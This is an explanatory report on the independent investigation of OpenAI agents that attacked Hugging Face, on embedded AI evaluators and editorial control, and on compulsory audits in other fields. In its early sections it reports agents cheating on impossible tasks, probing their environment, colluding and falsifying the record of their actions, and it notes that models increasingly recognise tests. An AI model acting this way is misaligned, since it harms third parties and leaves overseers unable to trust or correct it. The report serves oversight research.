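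The investigators knew that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they admit that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR had made a similar admission about its Frontier Risk Report in May, but the problem is worse for incident investigations because the company that most needs one may also have the most to lose by allowing it.

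A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. If companies would not do so voluntarily, the commenter wanted legislators to consider requiring it for serious incidents. With compulsory access, investigators would not have to fear not being invited back. Editorial control also came up in later talks about placing evaluators inside AI companies.

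### METR's own standard for an investigation

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wanted companies to record cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The Decoder summarises the questions METR wanted answered and the access it thought investigators would need, and the table compares these with what happened at OpenAI.

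| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Identify the models and conditions involved, and trace the agents' reasoning | Done, with some information about the main model redacted |
| Establish which safeguards were active | Partly; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| Look for deception and for collusion between agents | Done in detail |
| Find out whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
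| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the company's remedies would work | Out of scope |
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but the main model was not |
| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |

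The investigation gave a good account of what the agents had done but a poor one of why they had become inclined to do it. OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution after the attack, but it prevented the most direct test of how the model would behave in other situations.

METR had also suggested removing parts of a model's training data to see how its behaviour changes, which would have taken far longer than six days. It had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. By that standard, the work at OpenAI was a good first investigation.

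OpenAI itself investigated the causes in training. It found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that some had earned rewards for doing so. It also found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues independently concluded that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of the training.

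### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI took its first steps before the investigators arrived. On 20 July it blocked the test that had led to the attack and cut network access from the test environment. By 23 July it had shut down work involving the main model's family and locked away the weights. It missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.

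Before the reports appeared, OpenAI also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. That day OpenAI set out further changes, with more detail in its technical report:

- Monitoring: OpenAI now requires automatic checks of the chain of thought in all reinforcement learning and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, then its next release, the rule covers every other use with tools as well.
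- Incident response: The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour to escalate, who must respond, and who may stop or restart work.
- Training: OpenAI is giving models more reward for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to keep to their original permissions.
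- Security: OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly, adding independent network controls and using its own models to look for weaknesses.

Some of these measures were unfinished. For instance, OpenAI was still developing a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answered an alert. The plan also contains no amendment to the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI does not cite METR or Redwood for any of the changes. It says only that their assessment "informed its own analysis", and that many of its training methods were in development well before the incident. The investigators could still have influenced the plan, because OpenAI had been reading their drafts since the beginning of August. Two of the training changes, on impossible tasks and on instructions from other agents, address problems that the investigators described. But OpenAI was studying the same agents and could have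 reached the same conclusions alone. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's remedies, so unlike with gpt-oss, there is no agreed list of recommendations to check.

The clearest effect of the outside work was that OpenAI assembled the larger set of transcripts, after the investigators showed that the first set lacked most of the relevant activity.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their chain of thought, which the new monitors read. But OpenAI based this claim on its own test of an attack it already understood, and the investigators had no mandate to check the claim.

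## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI let the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack into the company for six days. Less than three weeks after the investigators published their report, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised outside evaluators much deeper access, which would let them work inside the companies and see roughly what an employee sees.

Dario Amodei made this promise for Anthropic on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

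On 29 September executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", and Reuters noted that it did not specify how companies should conduct the reviews.

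That leaves the companies to decide who chooses the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see and who controls publication. A company could plausibly comply by hiring a firm to read its safety documents once, which is much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

### What embedding adds to testing a finished model

Most outside testers get a model shortly before its release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often have only 10 to 14 days' notice. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio received four, so it tested less than it had planned. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

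Embedded evaluators would start work earlier. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which outsiders can rarely do, and report incidents.

Models increasingly recognise tests, so giving testers more time with the finished model would not achieve the same thing. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that researchers are losing the ability to see how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. An evaluator inside the company can read records of models doing ordinary work for its staff, when the models have less reason to suspect a test.

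Training records are also useful because a model's test results may not show what it learned from training. If a model lies in an early test and the company trains it until it stops, it may have become honest, or it may have learned to lie only when it is unlikely to be caught. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. To do this well, an evaluator would need earlier versions of the model and details of its training. METR's short placements at AI companies had already shown that outsiders can learn a lot from internal records.

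However, evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may start to share their assumptions, especially if they rely on those staff to explain the data.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to expose flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but said it was still working out many details. It also noted that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

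Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. This forecast covers general spending, so we can't infer from it how much Anthropic will pay Faculty or how many evaluators Faculty will send.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that the company did not think evaluation should work this way in the long run. Anthropic would prefer funding from a common pool or from governments, but says the work is too urgent to wait. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, though Anthropic has not said when the arrangement should end.

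Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious problem than the fee. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Its purpose is to get more businesses to use Anthropic's tools. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture could lose its evaluation contract and also make fewer sales to its own customers. NPR found that neither company addressed the conflict in its press release, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

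Accenture will also work with other developers, and Anthropic promised to announce more evaluators "in the coming weeks", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other organisations that would fund themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. If these pilots go ahead, Anthropic will have both paid and self-funded evaluators, and readers could compare the two groups' reports.

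### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei promised in September to let evaluators publish their main conclusions "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Either measure could weaken the review. Employees may speak less freely in front of a company observer, and the ban would make it harder to compare the companies.

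Even if everyone acts in good faith, information may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A new training method that makes a model much more capable is valuable to competitors, but an evaluator may need to mention it to explain why the model is dangerous. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

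Anthropic's distinction gives it the most control over the evaluators with the most reason to be lenient. Reuters does not say which firms count as new, but Faculty probably does, since it is only starting this work at Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore be able to approve reports by an evaluator that it pays and whose parent company is its business partner. METR, which takes no payment, would not need that approval.

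OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is an improvement on its practice in June, when its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Contracts may still limit what evaluators can publish. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the AI company's consent. If a company defines "confidential" broadly enough, it can use such a clause to remove most of a report's evidence without changing its conclusion.

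### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (CNBC, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

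Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So his job had included dealing with evaluators, but this doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him. The two explanations may overlap, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator too much. Without seeing the messages and the rules that OpenAI applied to them, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

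The dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more for embedded evaluation than the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is a second-hand account from someone in dispute with the company. But if it is even partly right, evaluators will hear less about problems that nobody has written down, which are among the main things they could learn by working inside a company.

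### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, it offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying these efforts support its commitments under the White House accord.

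Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months, which means they can't finish before mid-March 2027. They will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
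- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect this.

This design is sensible because the failure of one claim affects how much to rely on the others. For example, if it can't detect a model's reasoning about subversion, finding no attempts at subversion in OpenAI's internal records is much less reassuring.

Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

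The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

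Requiring confirmation is somewhat justified, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. Making Apollo tell OpenAI about employees who approach it is harder to justify. An employee can't report a problem in confidence if the evaluator has to inform the employer first, particularly after the October dismissals.

METR will study the largest reinforcement learning run that OpenAI has conducted, including bad behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and query versions of the model saved during training. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not run the main model at all. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the new work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

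Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of its findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to supplying a service than to reviewing the company.

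Critics objected that none of this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

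OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The critics are right about Altman's promise, because employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. But the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, as Mowshowitz accepts. He also noticed that OpenAI had cited the accord and left out the promise, so the company may now be judging itself by the less demanding of the two.

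### The evaluators' conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, outside evaluators set out their own terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, and over 200 had signed by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories wanted all frontier AI companies to admit evaluators and let them examine training, deployment, safeguards and serious incidents as well as the models.

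The table compares the main conditions with what each company has accepted.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Met by Accenture | Met by all four |
| No other significant business with the company | Not met, because of the joint business group with Accenture | Doubtful for Goodfire, whose work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| No reward that depends on the findings | Pays Accenture directly, with no sign that the fee depends on findings | Said in 2025 that it does not tie assessors' pay to findings |
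| Full editorial control for the evaluator | Accepted for evaluators it knows, not for new firms | Gives up approval of whole reports but keeps the right to redact |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Accepted in principle, with one named in September | Accepted, with four named |
| Openness about methods, access and terms | Many details still open in September | Detailed for Apollo, vague for Goodfire |
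| Broad access | Promised, at the level of an employee | Limited to agreed questions, models and staff |

The two companies' arrangements have different weaknesses. OpenAI chose evaluators with fewer outside interests but gave them narrower access, while Anthropic promised broader access to an evaluator with a large commercial stake in Anthropic's success. Anthropic's promise is also harder to assess because the company had released few of the kinds of practical terms that OpenAI was criticised for.

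The signatories also wanted companies to let evaluators report disagreements with employees. Apollo's terms make this difficult. If an OpenAI researcher privately thinks a safeguard doesn't work, Apollo can publish that opinion only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish the point some other way.

The letter also includes a demand for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. The Reuters article mentions no commitment on this from either company. Such protection would need to cover evaluators who lose access after writing a critical report, and ideally employees who speak to them.

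The signatories have their own interests at stake. The forum that published the letter is an industry group, and its chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, which later became one of OpenAI's assessors. A ban on evaluators doing other significant business with the companies they assess favours small nonprofits over consulting firms such as Accenture. It is still a good rule, because an evaluator that also sells a company's products has an obvious reason to avoid criticising them.

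### Whether there are enough evaluators

Funding for evaluators has grown quickly. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. That is about five times as much, though the commitments may cover several years of spending. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026.

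Qualified evaluators are still scarce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and by November it had agreed to work at OpenAI while also publishing studies of Anthropic. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. An evaluator that wants to grow therefore has to hire people away from the companies it evaluates or train new ones. A rule against working at two companies at once would make the shortage worse.

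The companies can also afford to buy the evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. It is good that Goodfire refused, but a system of outside review shouldn't depend on small organisations turning down offers of that size.

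Evaluators already use AI to make up for a lack of staff, as the Hugging Face investigators did, even though it makes mistakes. More staff would help. Probably the best argument for involving a firm as large as Accenture is that it can hire and train people faster than a nonprofit can, although they will need time to learn how frontier models work.

### Company payment and dependence on access

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will "dry up". Faculty faces this problem at Anthropic, and the joint business group makes it worse. But Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing one evaluation contract more easily than a small firm that works only for AI companies.

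Evaluators funded by donations don't need fees from the companies they review, but donations create other ties. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That rules out direct company funding, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks's complaint about links to investors and staff.

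Donations do not give an evaluator access either. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its need for access "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

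Dependence on access seems to be a larger problem than company payment, because it affects every evaluator, whoever pays. Evaluators paid by the company usually depend on access too, so payment is a second reason for caution. There is also some evidence that dependence affects reports. Reuters noted that the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged that some of their judgement calls were influenced by the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. No comparable record exists yet for Faculty.

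The two problems also need different solutions. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic says it favours, would let an evaluator criticise a company without losing a fee, but the company could still refuse to admit it again. A long contract that the company cannot end because of a critical finding would help prevent that, as would a legal duty to admit evaluators, which Kokotajlo supports. Under the voluntary system, OpenAI will decide whether to keep Apollo beyond its four months at about the time Apollo is writing up its findings.

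## What legally required audits have achieved: pollution, hiring software and online platforms

If the law required audits, AI companies could not refuse them, but they might still be able to choose a lenient auditor or help decide what counts as a pass. Other fields have had compulsory audits for years, and researchers have studied three schemes closely: pollution audits of factories in India, bias audits of hiring software in New York, and audits of large online platforms in the European Union. The Indian evidence is by far the strongest on cause and effect because it comes from a randomised experiment, but factory pollution is the furthest of the three subjects from AI.

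### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the factory three times, for about a day each, measures pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the ordinary rules the factory chooses the auditor and pays it directly.

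The scheme's rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. A factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

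Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories eligible for the audit in two heavily polluted regions, most of them textile plants. They picked 233 at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. For the first group they changed four things:

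- Choice: the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Payment: a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Checking: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
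- Bonuses: in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

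Under the old rules, much of the auditors' reporting was false. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

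The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit for particles, so some false reporting continued. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms tended to report more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

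Factories with better audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other factories' (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the difference was in water pollution. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Plants could cut pollution substantially and still exceed the limits. On one common measure of water pollution, the limit is 30 milligrams per litre, but wastewater from plants without further treatment averaged 191. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams, would still leave that average at about 148.

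The dirtiest factories made the reductions, probably because factories only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

### What the trial says about choosing and paying a reviewer

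The trial is the best available evidence that auditors report differently when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. Under the old rules, auditors won business by being known for leniency. In every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and AI evaluation mostly works the same way. Anthropic, for instance, chooses and pays Faculty.

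But the trial tested a package of changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay without doing better work. Checks are weaker if lenient auditors still get more clients, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. They have some separate evidence for the bonuses, because reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but that comparison was not randomised.

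So the trial gives only partial support to Anthropic's idea of paying evaluators from a common pool. A pool removes the fee as a reason to be lenient, but in Gujarat someone other than the factory also chose the auditor and checked the work. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the trial doesn't show how to persuade an industry to pay into a pool year after year. The researchers estimate the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

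### Why the result may not carry over to AI

The main difficulty is that no instrument measures AI risk the way a meter measures pollution. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe and compare their reading with the auditor's. If one evaluator concludes that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer and another is unsure, no measurement can show which is right. Nor could anyone have scored METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports for accuracy. Paying evaluators to agree with a second assessor might even make matters worse, since it would reward both for giving the conventional answer.

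Some parts of an AI audit can still be checked in this way. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, recount the answers to a staff survey, or take a random sample of records and see whether the first team had them all. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used random samples similarly. A regulator could require such spot checks without deciding how dangerous a model is.

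Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies would also be harder. In the trial's first year there were 42 audit firms for 473 factories, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models. A new evaluator needs weeks or months to understand a company's systems, while the Gujarat auditors needed a day per visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's business, which seems sensible for AI. Companies still wouldn't choose their evaluators, and evaluators wouldn't have to start again with a new company every year.

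Finally, the Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and in the year before the trial it had done this to about 10% of the factories. Better information led to cleaner water partly because the regulator was prepared to act on it. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that the effect might fade if auditors and checkers began to collude.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

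New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

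The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose that 300 men and 200 women apply for a job and the tool decides who gets an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 40 ÷ 40 = 1.00 |
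| Women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 25 ÷ 40 = 0.63 |

Women are selected at 63% of the rate for men. If the tool gives scores instead of choosing candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in the example, at 0.63, is well below that. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish this result, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although it might be sued under other laws.

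The ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it can mislead. If the most successful group's selection rate is 40%, selecting three applicants instead of four from a group of ten changes that group's ratio from 1.00 to 0.75. The ratio also doesn't explain why the groups' rates differ or measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, and a tool that chose at random could have a ratio of 1.00.

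### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found published audits from 18 of them, under 5%, and the required notices from 13. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers had to publish anything, so these low figures may not mean widespread noncompliance.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that gives a candidate's score the same weight as an interview can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. Nobody outside the company normally sees the weights, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone or give reasons. According to Consumer Reports' *New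 Research*, companies are essentially left to determine whether the law covers them.

Employers have a good reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them. The compliance study argued that an audit showing bias could attract lawsuits, so a company's lawyers might consider it safer to break the law than to publish the audit. If employers follow this advice, the published audits will mostly be favourable, and a reader who averages them will conclude that hiring software is fairer than it is.

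The published audits are also hard to use. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected and analysed all the public audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, and reported in *Auditing the Audits* that they were difficult to find and read. A job seeker who wants to know about one employer can't be expected to make a similar effort.

### What the state found when it checked the city

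The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In his December 2025 report he called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). He criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed employers.

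RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. One company may account for several of the 17, but the difference is still too large to put down to a few borderline cases.

The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Candidates often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. A system that relies on complaints will mostly miss the employers that ignored both duties and catch those that published something imperfect.

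The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More active enforcement would probably increase the number of published audits. It would do less to settle which tools the law covers, because an inspector who found no audit would still have to prove how much weight the employer gave the software.

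The best test of the law would be whether audits led employers to change or abandon biased tools. None of these counts measures that. Measuring it would require impact ratios for the same tools before and after their audits, including audits that were never published.

### Who audits the large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about which companies it covers. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and had designated 28 by the end of August 2026. The companies that run them must, among other things, handle reports of illegal content properly, explain their recommendation algorithms, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as those to elections, children and public health. Article 37 also requires them to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether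 they comply with the Act. They must publish the audit and their response to the auditor's recommendations.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists EY as the auditor of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG as TikTok's and Deloitte as LinkedIn's. X was the only one of these social networks to hire a different firm, FTI Consulting.

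### Positive and negative conclusions

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and then gives an overall opinion. The two levels give very different impressions:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 18 of 19 | 19 of 21 |
| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
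| Individual conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions come from Compact (2026), a trade publication, and the individual conclusions come from KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026). In the first round, only Wikipedia avoided a negative overall opinion. In the second, Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Compact counts 23 platforms in the second round but gives results for only 21. The other two may be Temu and XNXX, which had not published their reports.

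Both sets of figures can be right because one serious failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each of 30 duties, independently, it would have an 84% chance of failing at least one. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform is doing, and the individual conclusions are more informative.

Some platforms probably improved, but the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is not strong evidence that they did. KPMG audits platforms itself and has an interest in showing that audits work. The three percentages for each year also add up to 100, so they seem to leave out the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. If an auditor gives no conclusion on a duty where it previously gave a negative one, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

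### Where the auditors gave no opinion

Auditors often gave no conclusion where the Commission was already investigating. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave none for 14 provisions, including the main ones on systemic risk and the protection of children. It explained that the Commission might have significant evidence it had not seen. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach.

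Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows it. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY could have reported what it found and warned that other evidence might exist. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The worry is understandable for an accounting firm, but as a result a platform gets the least outside scrutiny on the duties it is most likely to have broken.

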